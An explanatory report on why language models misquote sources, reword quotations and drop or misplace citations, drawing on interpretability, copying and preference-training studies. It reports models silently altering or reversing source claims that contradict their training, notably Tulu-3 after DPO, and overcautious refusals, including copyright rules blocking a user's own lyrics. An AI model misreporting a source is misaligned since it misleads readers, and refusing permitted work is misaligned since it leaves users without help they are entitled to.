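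Few heads ranked near the top on both scores, and the top heads on each score gave weight to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its top token heads gave most weight to "window", the next token to copy. Its top concept heads gave most weight to "ane", because a network tends to store the meaning of a whole word at its last token.

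Feucht and colleagues tested whether concept heads simply copy several tokens at once, regardless of meaning. They measured how much each head helped predict random tokens two steps ahead. Some heads helped, but the largest effects were at least three times smaller than for real names.

Single heads have small effects, and even the strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the later token by only about 0.1 percentage points. For a stronger test, the researchers disabled many heads together by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,024 ordinary documents, which removed anything specific to the text. They then gave the models numbered lists of ten words to copy, capitalize, translate into English, or match with synonyms or antonyms. The table summarizes the results for Llama-2-7B.

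| Task | With token heads disabled | With concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalize English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

Only the token heads can copy text that has no meaning, and translation depends on the concept heads. Either kind can copy an ordinary English word, so a model can often reproduce the right word without looking up its exact tokens.

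Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9B, however, disabling the token heads also made the model worse at translation and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suggest that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated in Pythia, which was trained on less than a sixth as much text as any of the other models.

In another experiment, the researchers took the output of Llama-2-7B's top 80 concept heads while the model was translating a word from Spanish into Italian, and inserted it into a prompt asking the model to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. In one example, the Spanish word meant "child", and the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads had supplied the meaning, and the rest of the model had put it into Chinese. Information that works across languages is unlikely to reliably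 distinguish "drug" from "medicine" in English, so a model that relied on concept heads alone would have to choose between them some other way.

### A sentence copied without the token heads

The experiment closest to quotation used a 29-word sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*. Feucht and colleagues put the sentence in the prompt twice to encourage Llama-2-7B to write it again. The intact model copied it exactly. With the top 32 token heads disabled, about 3% of the total, the model kept most of the meaning and many of the words but made these changes:

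- It left out "not without pleasure", with nothing to mark the gap.
- It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", which is the more usual preposition.
- It replaced "in many cases" with "many times", and "my poet's" with "his".
- It moved "a kind of opalescent light" to the end of the sentence.

These unmarked omissions and substitutions also appear in real misquotations. Other models changed the meaning more. OLMo-2-7B wrote that the narrator had reread the poet's lines, but in the original he had reread his own comments on them. Pythia-6.9B added that the narrator agreed with the comments, which is not in the original sentence. When the researchers disabled only 16 of Pythia's token heads and gave it a longer opening, it kept every word and moved only one phrase.

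The same thing happened with computer code. Asked to repeat a short loop that collects every second item in a list, Llama-3-8B rewrote it as a single line. The other three models also failed to reproduce the code, and only Llama-3-8B's version still did the same job.

People can show a similar pattern when they read. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". According to one theory, readers can either turn letters into sounds or go straight to the meaning of a whole word. Feucht and colleagues named their dual-route model after this theory, but the comparison is only an analogy.

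### Does this cause ordinary misquotations?

These experiments show that a model can copy the meaning of a sentence without its exact words. They don't show that this causes the misquotations users see, because ordinary models have all their heads working, and in the *Pale Fire* example the intact model made no mistakes.

The sentence and code results are also individual examples, with no measured error rate. The program sampled tokens at its default settings, so chance affected some of the wording. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because that was enough to produce paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. The word-list results, which used 1,024 prompts per task, are stronger evidence that the two kinds of head do different jobs. But all four models were small, and none had been trained to follow instructions. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on GPT-5.5 or Gemini, because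 the tests require access to the network's internal numbers.

Still, the findings suggest how a source margin could become small. Suppose the next word in the source is "drug". Token heads would raise the logit of "drug" alone, while concept heads might also raise that of "medicine". If the answer has already used "medicine" several times, the rest of the network may raise its logit further. The model would then copy correctly only if the token heads raised the logit of "drug" enough to keep it higher. This is an inference. Training that rewards rewording could also give "medicine" the higher logit, even with the token heads working normally.

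The explanation accounts well for synonyms and rearranged phrases. It explains less well why a model stops a quotation early, because stopping early loses the meaning of the missing text as well as its words.

Researchers could test the idea directly by measuring the token heads' contribution at the point where an intact model misquotes a source. If their contribution were unusually weak there, and strengthening it restored the right word, that would be good evidence that the heads caused the error.

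### Losing the place in repetitive text

Even strong token heads can promote the wrong word if they match the wrong part of the source. Wen and colleagues distinguish between two ways of finding the right part:

- **Copying by position** means tracking how far the copy has got and fetching the token at the same point in the source. After 40 tokens, the model needs the source's 41st.
- **Copying by local match** means finding the last few tokens of the copy in the source and fetching the one that follows, as induction heads do.

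Copying by position works no matter how repetitive the text is, but it is harder for a network to learn because the distance back to the right token depends on the length of the source string, so the model has to work it out for each string. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can do this, at least for strings up to some maximum length. The failures of much larger models therefore probably reflect what they learned in training, not a basic limit on what such networks can do.

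Local matching is easier but fails when the same few tokens occur in several places. In "0110110110", for example, "011" is followed by "0" every time, so matching it gives the right next symbol but doesn't show which repetition the copy has reached. The model can then skip a repetition, add one or stop at the wrong point.

Wen and colleagues suspect that large models use a mixture of the two methods. Their most direct evidence comes from a tiny model they trained to copy strings of 0s and 1s. Some of its heads gave weight to the markers around the source string, which would help it track position. Others showed the pattern expected from local matching. In a failed copy, the final head gave weight to the correct token but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals. They couldn't inspect the commercial models this way, so their explanation for those is a conjecture based on the errors.

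### What the 2026 tests found

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus on three kinds of repetitive text. They set the temperature to zero where the service allowed it and left GPT-5.5 at its default.

| Text to copy | How the researchers made it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive string | Start with one symbol, put a random symbol between two copies of the string, and repeat | 128 to 4,095 symbols |
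| Lopsided string | Choose letters at random, with 95% "a" and 5% "b" | 128 to 4,095 letters |
| Number list | Generate 2 to 10 simulated instrument readings and repeat them in the same order | 200 to 500 numbers |

Each symbol in the strings was a single token, so tokenization can't explain the errors. The output limits allowed at least twice the length of the longest string. Scoring for the number lists ignored layout. But the task still required careful counting, because a list of 500 numbers made from five readings has 100 identical cycles, and an answer with 99 or 101 fails.

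Every model became less accurate as the text got longer, often falling well below 50%. Length alone could have caused this, so the researchers also tested strings that were all 1,000 letters long. They made each string by repeating a block of four to ten letters, then changing some letters at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all did worse when fewer letters had been changed and more of the repetition remained. This is the best evidence that repetition itself causes errors in large models.

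An exact-match score doesn't show which error a model made. The model might have lost its place, or it might have continued the regular pattern and missed the changed letters, and the score counts both as failures.

Wen and colleagues also trained models that differed only in how they represent the position of each token. Some used the standard method, which encodes the distance between tokens, and others used a new method that arranges text in a grid, with a new row at each line break. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, the token to copy is the same number of columns away whatever the length of the string. The table shows the share of lopsided strings that the largest models, with 1.4 billion parameters, copied exactly. These models had trained on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens.

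| Approximate length | Standard method | Grid method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 2,000 tokens | 26.8% | 100.0% |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.0% | 61.8% |

A better way of representing position can therefore prevent many of these failures, at least in small models trained on the task. The results for recursive strings are harder to trust, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the grid-based model at the longest length, 87.3% in the main results and 1.8% in the appendix. The grid might also help less with ordinary quotations, which often begin in the middle of a line.

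Guo and colleagues found that repetition can make the standard method fail even at lengths covered in training. They trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters and tested them near that limit. Models using the standard method copied 97% of random strings, 81% of strings with long runs of the same letter, and 26% of strings made of a single letter. The last figure is an average of three training runs whose results varied widely.

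Single-letter strings are hard to copy because the standard method uses position only to decide how much weight each token gets. If all the tokens carry the same information, changing their weights doesn't change the result. Guo and colleagues built a model that puts position into the information its heads retrieve, and it copied all three kinds of string perfectly at that length. When they moved the position information back into the weights, the model still predicted every letter of the single-letter strings correctly but never predicted the end at the right point.

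### Repeated clauses, tables and boilerplate

These results suggest that models are more likely to misquote documents with repeated or nearly repeated wording. This is an inference, since the tests used artificial strings. Consider an invented contract with two similar clauses:

> The Supplier shall give notice of any breach within thirty days.
>
> The Customer shall give notice of any breach within sixty days.

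Suppose a model is quoting the Customer's clause and has reached "within". The last seven words appear in both clauses, so only the word before them, "Customer", shows which clause the model is copying. If the attention heads match too few words, they will make "thirty" more likely as well as "sixty". The model could then give the Customer the Supplier's deadline in a sentence that looks like contract language.

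The same problem could affect a table in which several drugs have the same starting dose but different maximum doses. After copying the starting dose, a model might continue with the maximum from another row. Nearly identical clauses also resemble the strings with a few changed letters. If the period is "thirty days" in nine clauses and "sixty" in the tenth, a model might continue the pattern and write "thirty" again, losing the exception, which is often the detail a reader needs.

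When boilerplate repeats word for word, a model that jumps from one copy to another still gets the wording right until the copies diverge. But it may continue into the wrong next paragraph or credit the quotation to the wrong section.

The failure rates from the 2026 tests don't apply to documents like these, because even a repetitive contract contains names, headings and clause numbers that help to identify a place in the text. The contract scores from the temperature-zero tests don't show whether near-duplicate clauses cause misquotation, because many of the failures probably involved layout or the choice of clauses. A fairer test would ask a model to quote the same clause from two versions of a contract, one with a near-duplicate of that clause and one without.

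## What in training and product rules pushes models to reword and shorten?

A model's logits come from its training, and exact quotation is only a small part of what training rewards. People who rate answers tend to favor fluent, concise ones. Most of the text a model learns from is spelled correctly, so a misprint in a source is an improbable next token. Safety training discourages false or harmful claims, and companies restrict how much copyrighted text their products reproduce.

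Any of these could lead a model to reword or shorten a quotation, but experiments have directly shown only that models correct errors in text they should copy. For the rest, researchers have measured related behavior, such as altered summaries and refusals, so the effect on quotations is an inference.

### Fluent and brief answers

Besides training a model on examples of good answers, developers usually give it preference training. People or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first builds a reward model that predicts which answers people will like. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

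A rater who sees only the answer can judge how well it reads but not whether its quotations are exact. To a rater who doesn't have Guideline A, "stop after two weeks" looks as good as "stop over two weeks". Such ratings can reward smoother wording without penalizing misquotation.

Human ratings show why readers like rewording and what they lose by it. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 paid annotators judge answers to 480 questions, including web searches, medical questions and requests to explain something to a third-grader. GPT-4 first answered each question mostly in word-for-word quotations from sources. It then turned that answer into a paraphrase, a condensed version, and a version with extra information. The annotators also judged plain lists of source extracts and answers from two other systems, one of them Google's Gemini.

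The further the wording moved from the sources, the more fluent and useful the annotators found it. Condensing often helped more than rewording. On medical questions and questions that require combining several facts, the paraphrases seemed about as useful as the quotations, while the condensed versions were more useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quotations gave facts about each director but didn't answer the question, while the condensed version began with "No". When asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, GPT-4 produced nine quotations in a row, which the condensed version reduced to four sentences.

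Annotators needed over 40% more time to check a paraphrased sentence against its citations than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for the most freely worded answers.

The study probably exaggerates how much readers dislike quotations. Worledge and colleagues generated each quoted answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks, so quotations made up 82% of the text on average. A short answer with one exact quotation after each claim would read much better. They also report that usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the largest rise possible on their scale of 1 to 3. They may therefore have rescaled the ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

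The ratings in this study make it plausible that preference training favors condensed paraphrase as the default way to answer, although nobody rated misquotations and no model was trained on the ratings. But the models that copied best in the clinical study, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, are commercial models that presumably went through preference training, so the training doesn't stop a model from quoting exactly when told to.

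### Errors that models correct

Suppose a copy of Guideline A contains the misprint "should no receive the drug". In ordinary text, "should not receive" is far more common than "should no receive", so training gives "not" a high logit. The attention heads that copy tokens raise the logit of "no", but if the logit of "not" is still higher, the model corrects the misprint even at temperature zero.

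The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, produced a direct test of this. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes one winning task, Resisting Correction, which has 7,344 examples. Each prompt tells the model to repeat the input and shows a few sentences with correct copies. The last sentence contains something odd, such as a typo, a grammatical error or a changed word in a famous quotation. One reads "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and the model must continue the copy after "follow". The researchers compared the probabilities of "prios" and "priors", so random sampling played no part.

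Small models usually copied the error. Larger models, which predict ordinary text better, corrected it more often. In several series, accuracy began to rise again in the largest models, and *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that some of the contest's other trends also reversed in Google's much larger PaLM. But among the series that recovered on Resisting Correction, only DeepMind's Chinchilla did better at its largest size than at its smallest.

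The decline was steeper in two model series trained with human ratings, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This is the most direct evidence that preference training can make a model worse at copying text it is given. It isn't conclusive, because McKenzie and colleagues gave Anthropic's models plain text instead of the dialogue format they were designed for, which may have affected the results.

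These models are now several generations old. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) repeated the task with Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three became more accurate when they reasoned longer, perhaps because reasoning lets a model detect the error and recall that it should be kept.

More recent tests of copying flawed text mostly use pictures of pages. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs identify the characters in these pictures with little or no knowledge of which words are likely. Many organizations now instead use vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also process images. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered words on 500 printed English pages and asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read one highlighted word per page.

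| Change to the word | Copied exactly | Corrected to the original word |
|---|---|---|
| Middle letters shuffled | 69.2% | 4.9% |
| Letters replaced with similar-looking ones | 62.8% | 6.0% |
| Letters replaced at random | 76.2% | 0.0% |

The remaining answers were wrong in other ways, though most were close to correct. The model corrected only words that still resembled real ones, and it never corrected a shuffled word of eight letters or more.

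Lee and colleagues also had 15 systems transcribe whole pages. The two traditional OCR programs never restored the original spelling of a shuffled word. Neither did Gemini 3 Flash, so language models don't inevitably make such corrections. Another model, olmOCR-2-7B, restored the original spelling in 59% of its errors on shuffled words. The researchers asked the general-purpose models for all the text on the page without mentioning misspellings, so some users might have welcomed the corrections.

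When a model reads text from an image, it can be hard to tell a correction from a misreading. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, altered letters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text and had five vision-language models read it at temperature zero. The share of wrong characters rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 points for two traditional text-recognition programs. The models could be repairing implausible text, but the researchers caution that they may instead be worse at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters.

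*LinguDistill* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause, because it compares two versions of the same small model, one with stronger language skills. On text that doesn't form real words, the weaker version failed on 4 of 50 items and the stronger version failed on 11, for example by turning "PEAEC" into "peace".

Models also correct errors inconsistently. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, a Qwen 3.6 model corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for "bees", but kept "permamentes", a misspelling of the Spanish word for "permanent". A reader who sees one preserved error therefore can't assume that the model preserved the others.

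A pasted document reaches the model as tokens, with no blurred or ambiguous letters, so it should be easier to copy than a picture. The older text-only results show that models can still correct the text they are copying. None of these studies measures how often current chatbots correct misprints when asked to quote a document.

### When a remembered version competes with the source

Famous text can influence a model's output much more strongly than ordinary spelling does. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes how Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, produced a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. At each step, the next token of the book was far more probable than any plausible alternative.

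Memory helps the model copy a source in the context if the source matches the version it remembers, but it can cause errors when the two differ slightly. If a new edition of a guideline changes "two weeks" to "four weeks" after hundreds of websites have repeated the old sentence for years, the copying heads raise the logit of "four" while memory raises the logit of "two". The model could then quote the new edition with the old number, and readers who remember the old wording would not notice the error.

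Another task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, Memo Trap, gives models an instruction that conflicts with a memorized phrase. In one example, the model must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". Larger models generally did worse, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. In the 2025 rerun, longer reasoning helped o3 and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when it reasoned at length.

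Memo Trap shows that memorized text can lead a model to disobey an instruction, but its tasks don't give the model a source sentence to copy. Resisting Correction, which uses altered famous quotations, is a closer match for misquotation.

This problem should affect only text that appears many times in training data, such as scripture, well-known laws, song lyrics and standard software licenses. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested had not memorized most of the books. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), all nine models could complete a popular riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth", but there were others that none of them had memorized. A model is unlikely to have memorized wording that competes with the text of a private contract, except in the boilerplate.

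### Claims that conflict with a model's training

A source with no spelling errors can still make a claim that contradicts what a model learned in training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report such claims accurately. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair share a template, but one claim agrees with what models have learned and the other contradicts it. One contradictory claim is that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose.

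Each model had to summarize every document in one sentence, with greedy decoding, and a second model judged the summaries. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as the document stated it, even if a separate note called the claim false. Softening, correcting or reversing the claim counted as unfaithful, and so did refusing to answer.

The main measure is how much more often a model summarizes a document faithfully when the document agrees with the model's own answer than when it contradicts it. This gap was positive for all 22 model versions tested, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. It was close to zero on contested political and historical questions, where models have no firm answer.

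Zahraei and colleagues also ran a test closer to quotation, in which the model had to extract the conclusion "exactly as it is stated in the document". The table shows the gap in both tests for seven of the models.

| Model | Gap when summarizing (points) | Gap when extracting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 45.4 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after DPO | 31.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 | 2.5 |
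| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 11.8 |

For most of these models, asking for the document's own words removed much of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, but its 45.4-point gap may consist largely of refusals, which don't mislead readers about what the source says. The extraction results don't separate refusals from altered claims, but when the model summarized documents on safety-related topics that contradicted its training, it refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time.

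Tulu-3 70B, an openly available model, behaved more dangerously. After DPO, it reversed 46.9% of these safety-related claims without saying so. Before DPO, it reversed 6.2% of them and its overall gap was only 4.2 points, so the change came during preference training.

The researchers trained their own models with and without safety examples to test whether those examples were responsible. Removing them reduced the gap on safety-related topics from 40.4 to 32.9 points after DPO, so safety examples cause part of the effect, but about four fifths of the gap remained. Ordinary training to give true answers may account for some of the rest.

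The researchers also examined the reward model that Tulu-3's developers released. It scored a faithful answer above an unfaithful one in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions, 78.6% on safety-related topics, and 23.1% for documents with false everyday facts. A model trained to maximize these scores would often score higher by correcting a false fact than by reporting what the source says.

Changing the training can reduce the problem. When the researchers repeated the DPO stage for a smaller Tulu-3 model with faithful summaries as the preferred responses, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't test whether the new model was less safe or less capable.

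Telling models to report only what the document states helped some of them, but five of the 15 tested this way got worse. The instruction raised GPT-4o's share of faithful summaries of contradictory documents from 78.6% to 96.1%, and Claude's from 66.7% to 75.5%. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o summarized the radiation document as a study that had found "consistent evidence refuting" the claim.

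The test documents were false by design and written to sound authoritative, so the gaps don't show how often models alter real sources. When seven models summarized 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation without step-by-step reasoning, 37% to 46% of their summaries were unfaithful. They mostly softened the claims. Across all 4,592 responses, including those with step-by-step reasoning, the judge found only two that silently reversed a claim. But the judge was told to count phrases such as "claims" and "according to the document" as softening. A careful editor would use the same phrases for an unverified post, so some of the summaries marked unfaithful look like good practice.

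The study shows that preference training can make a model misreport text in its context, and the same training could plausibly make it reword quotations. But the study doesn't measure exact wording, so an extracted sentence could pass with every word changed if the claim stayed the same. Refusals are more clearly connected to quotation, as the first tool's refusal in the Ars Technica case shows.

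### Copyright limits

Copyright generally gives the owner of a work control over copies of it, though many countries allow short quotations for purposes such as criticism. The *Harry Potter* result shows why AI companies worry about copyright. Even a passage that rarely comes up can be a problem. If it appears in one of every 1,000 responses to a prompt and a million people try the prompt, about 1,000 of them will receive it.

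Companies can limit copying through the system prompt, a set of instructions they put in the model's context before the user's message. When the system prompt conflicts with the user's request, models generally follow the system prompt because their developers train them to. A user who asks for a full quotation can therefore get a short one, a paraphrase or a refusal, even though the model could have copied the passage.

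Users can't always find the rule that makes a model reword or shorten a quotation. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, notes that Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat models, but not the parts that govern tools. When Willison later asked Claude about a rule missing from a published prompt, Claude replied that more instructions follow the published text, including guidelines for web search and citation. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but Willison concluded that important parts remain unpublished.

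Some rules also apply to text that the user supplies. According to *Anthropic Updates Claude System Prompts to Strictly Block Copyrighted Lyrics and Text*, a brief second-hand summary of Willison's analysis, the updated prompt bars Claude from reproducing copyrighted lyrics, poems or book passages, even if the user pastes the text line by line or claims to have written it. A chatbot can't check who owns a text, which gives the company a reason for the rule. But the rule can also block a songwriter who wants help with their own lyrics, or a student who needs exact lines from a poem for an essay.

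A limit on length would create a different problem. Suppose a hidden rule caps quotations at 15 words. To fully support the advice to stop over two weeks, the model would need to quote both sentences of Guideline A, which total 18 words. It would have to leave the claim partly unsupported, cut words from the quotation or paraphrase.

A recitation filter is a program separate from the model that checks the output for long matches with existing text and stops the response if it finds one. Google's Gemini service, for example, marks such a stop with the code "RECITATION". Because the filter can interrupt even an accurate copy, it probably causes missing or unfinished quotations rather than reworded ones.

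Developers can also train a model to avoid exact copies. *ParaPO* (2025) shows that preference training can shift probability from exact wording to a paraphrase. The method uses pairs of memorized passages and paraphrases, with the paraphrase marked as preferred. To protect legitimate quotation, a variant marks the exact text as preferred when the prompt explicitly allows quotation. The method targets text recalled from training, and whether it also makes a model worse at copying supplied text is a separate question.

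Copyright rules can clearly shorten or prevent quotations. They may also cause misquotations, but this is less certain, because the model would have to paraphrase to comply with the rule and then put quotation marks around the paraphrase. Chat-product rules are unlikely to explain the errors in the clinical study, where the researchers wrote the instruction themselves and the sources were medical guidelines.

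Some refusals don't reflect a fixed rule. In *The Riddle Riddle*, GPT-5.4 refused to continue 4 of 30 riddles word for word, then continued all four on the first retry.

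## Why are citations left out, misplaced or given in the wrong form?

A model leaves out a citation when, at the end of a claim, it produces a token other than the one that would open the citation. An instruction to cite is part of the context, so it makes the opening token more likely but doesn't rule out the alternatives. The model can therefore finish an answer without citing anything, and no error appears as it would if a user left a required field blank in a web form.

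Most researchers rely on such instructions anyway. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 78% of the studies used prompting to get models to cite evidence.

### A bracket or a full stop

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small openly available model, to find out how it chooses whether to cite. They told it to answer factual questions and to put "[1]" after any information from the supplied document. In one example, the model is asked for the capital of Uganda, which the document gives as Kampala. After the model writes "Kampala", the main candidates for the next token are an opening bracket and a full stop. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and compared the logits of these two tokens.

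Many parts of the network contributed to the bracket's lead. Disrupting a single attention head could remove more than 60% of the effect, but restoring one usually recovered only 10% to 30%, so it was easier to stop the model from citing than to make it cite. Strengthening the most important parts by 20% produced over 90% of the missing citations, but across the full set of questions it also slightly increased the number of citations to irrelevant documents.

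The experiment shows that the bracket's lead depends partly on a simple match, such as "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. A model could therefore recall an answer from training and still cite the document. The experiment doesn't measure how much the instruction contributes, because the instruction was the same in both runs.

Small risks add up across citations, as they do across the tokens of a quotation. If a model has a 95% chance of opening a citation bracket after each claim, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims will have all ten citations only about 60% of the time.

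### What goes wrong

Suppose a user supplies Guidelines A and B, and only Guideline A mentions the drug. The user asks for a quotation after each claim, followed by the source's label in square brackets, such as [A]. The table shows seven ways a model can break this instruction.

| Pattern | Invented example |
|---|---|
| No citation | The answer advises patients to avoid the drug and gives no source. |
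| All citations at the end | The answer makes two claims, then gives both quotations together. |
| Uncited closing summary | The answer cites both claims, then ends "In short, withdraw the drug gradually." |
| Quotation merged into the prose | The answer includes the guideline's second sentence without quotation marks or a label. |
| Too many citations | The answer attaches both [A] and [B] to every claim. |
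| Invented source label | The answer cites [C]. |
| Wrong format | The answer has "(see Guideline A)" instead of [A]. |

In the clinical study, GPT-4.1 mini grouped citations at the end of its answers, and Haiku 4.5 merged quotations into its prose. An uncited summary can change the points it repeats, even when those points already have citations. In the table, for example, "gradually" has replaced "over two weeks".

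Whether an uncited summary breaks the instruction depends on the wording. "Cite each claim" leaves it unclear whether a repeated claim needs another citation. The prompt in *VeriCite* (2025) is clearer: "Cite at least one passage in each sentence."

Models can also cite too many sources. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, showed models the titles and abstracts of 30 research papers and asked for a short review or opinion piece. In trial runs without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30. The researchers then set a maximum of ten, but left the Claude models out of the repeated rounds because those models didn't consistently keep to it. Invented references were rare, averaging at most 1.2% per prompt for any model.

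Some misplaced citations may result from the order of the documents. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) told two small models to follow every claim with a document label and a verbatim passage. On a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8% of the citations were to the first two documents. This suggests that the models favored early documents, unless the best evidence tended to come first. The models also often left out citations when the question needed only a yes or no.

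Claims that draw on several documents are harder to cite. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) found that models more often failed to cite complete evidence when the relation between answer and evidence was more complex. When van Dort and Heuss gave their model 6,808 questions that required several documents, it cited exactly the right ones only 0.1% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the model sometimes wrote phrases such as "from Document 1", which the scoring program didn't count.

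### Missing citations in answers about code

Arafat (2025) counted citation failures in 1,080 answers about computer code. Six small, openly available models each answered 180 questions about 30 Python projects, using code that a search system had found. The models had to cite a file and line numbers in the form [file:start-end]. A program checked whether the cited lines overlapped with the code in the context.

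The share of answers with a valid citation ranged from 62% for Mistral-7B to 88% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The table breaks down the failures.

| Failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | 48% | A correct explanation that names the relevant function but gives no location |
| Wrong format | 28% | "See map.py lines 492-664" |
| Invented location | 16% | Lines 123 to 145 of a file that doesn't exist |
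| Location outside the supplied code | 8% | A real file, but lines that weren't in the context |

A programmer could still use the answers in the wrong format, since lines 492 to 664 of map.py are easy to find, but a program written to read square brackets would need extra code to recognize the other format.

These compliance rates were measured more leniently than those in the clinical study, because an answer passed if it had one valid citation, however many claims it made. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For example, one passage gives the lowest compliance rate as 22% rather than 62%.

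When an answer had no valid citation, Arafat's software cited the location of the piece of code that the search system had ranked highest, without checking that the code supported the answer. It did this for 38% of Mistral-7B's answers. The top-ranked piece was relevant 87% of the time, so if that rate also holds for the answers that needed this fallback, about one in eight of the added citations was misleading. The overlap check can't catch these, because the added location always comes from the supplied code. Unless a system labels such citations, readers will assume that the model chose them.

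### When the instruction doesn't ask for exact words

A reworded quotation doesn't necessarily violate the model's instructions. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) asked models to draft education plans for preschool children with special needs. The models read parent-teacher interviews, which GPT-5.4 had written in Chinese, and listed each parent's concerns, with a quotation for each concern. The table shows how many quotations appeared word for word in the ten test interviews, ignoring spaces and some differences in character encoding.

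| Model | Exact quotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

Ignoring punctuation raises the last two figures to 59.4%, so some of the failures were only formatting differences.

Chen and Ou's instruction asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but didn't tell the model to copy those words exactly, so a tidied-up version arguably meets the request. In the clinical study, where the instruction asked for a verbatim passage, GPT-5.4 copied 94.3% of its quotations exactly. This shows that the model can copy accurately, which makes the vague instruction a likely cause of its low score on Chen and Ou's task. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because the two tasks also differ in language and source material.

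The other two models copied almost everything exactly under the same instruction. When an instruction doesn't specify how exact quotations must be, the result depends on how each model tends to quote, which training can change. Breeze-7B, a small model, copied 25.0% of its quotations exactly. After Chen and Ou trained it on 582 examples of the task, it copied 81.0% exactly, although the instruction still didn't mention exact copying.

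The prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers, leaves much less room for interpretation. It includes the instruction "Never paraphrase, modify, or add to the original text" and requires the model to preserve capitalization and punctuation, so even changing a comma is a violation.

### Many instructions at once

Models miss more instructions as the list of instructions gets longer. In IFScale, a widely used test, models must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored reports from 24 model configurations. With ten required words, every configuration included at least 92% of them. With 500, the best included 69% and the worst 7%. Kutomanov notes in a review of such tests that most errors were omissions when the number of required words was high.

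The chance that a model follows every instruction falls much faster. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules about length, wording and structure. The table shows the percentage of essays that broke no rules for three of the models.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
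| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |

A model can follow most of the rules and still score near zero. If it follows each of the 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy all of them in fewer than 2% of its essays.

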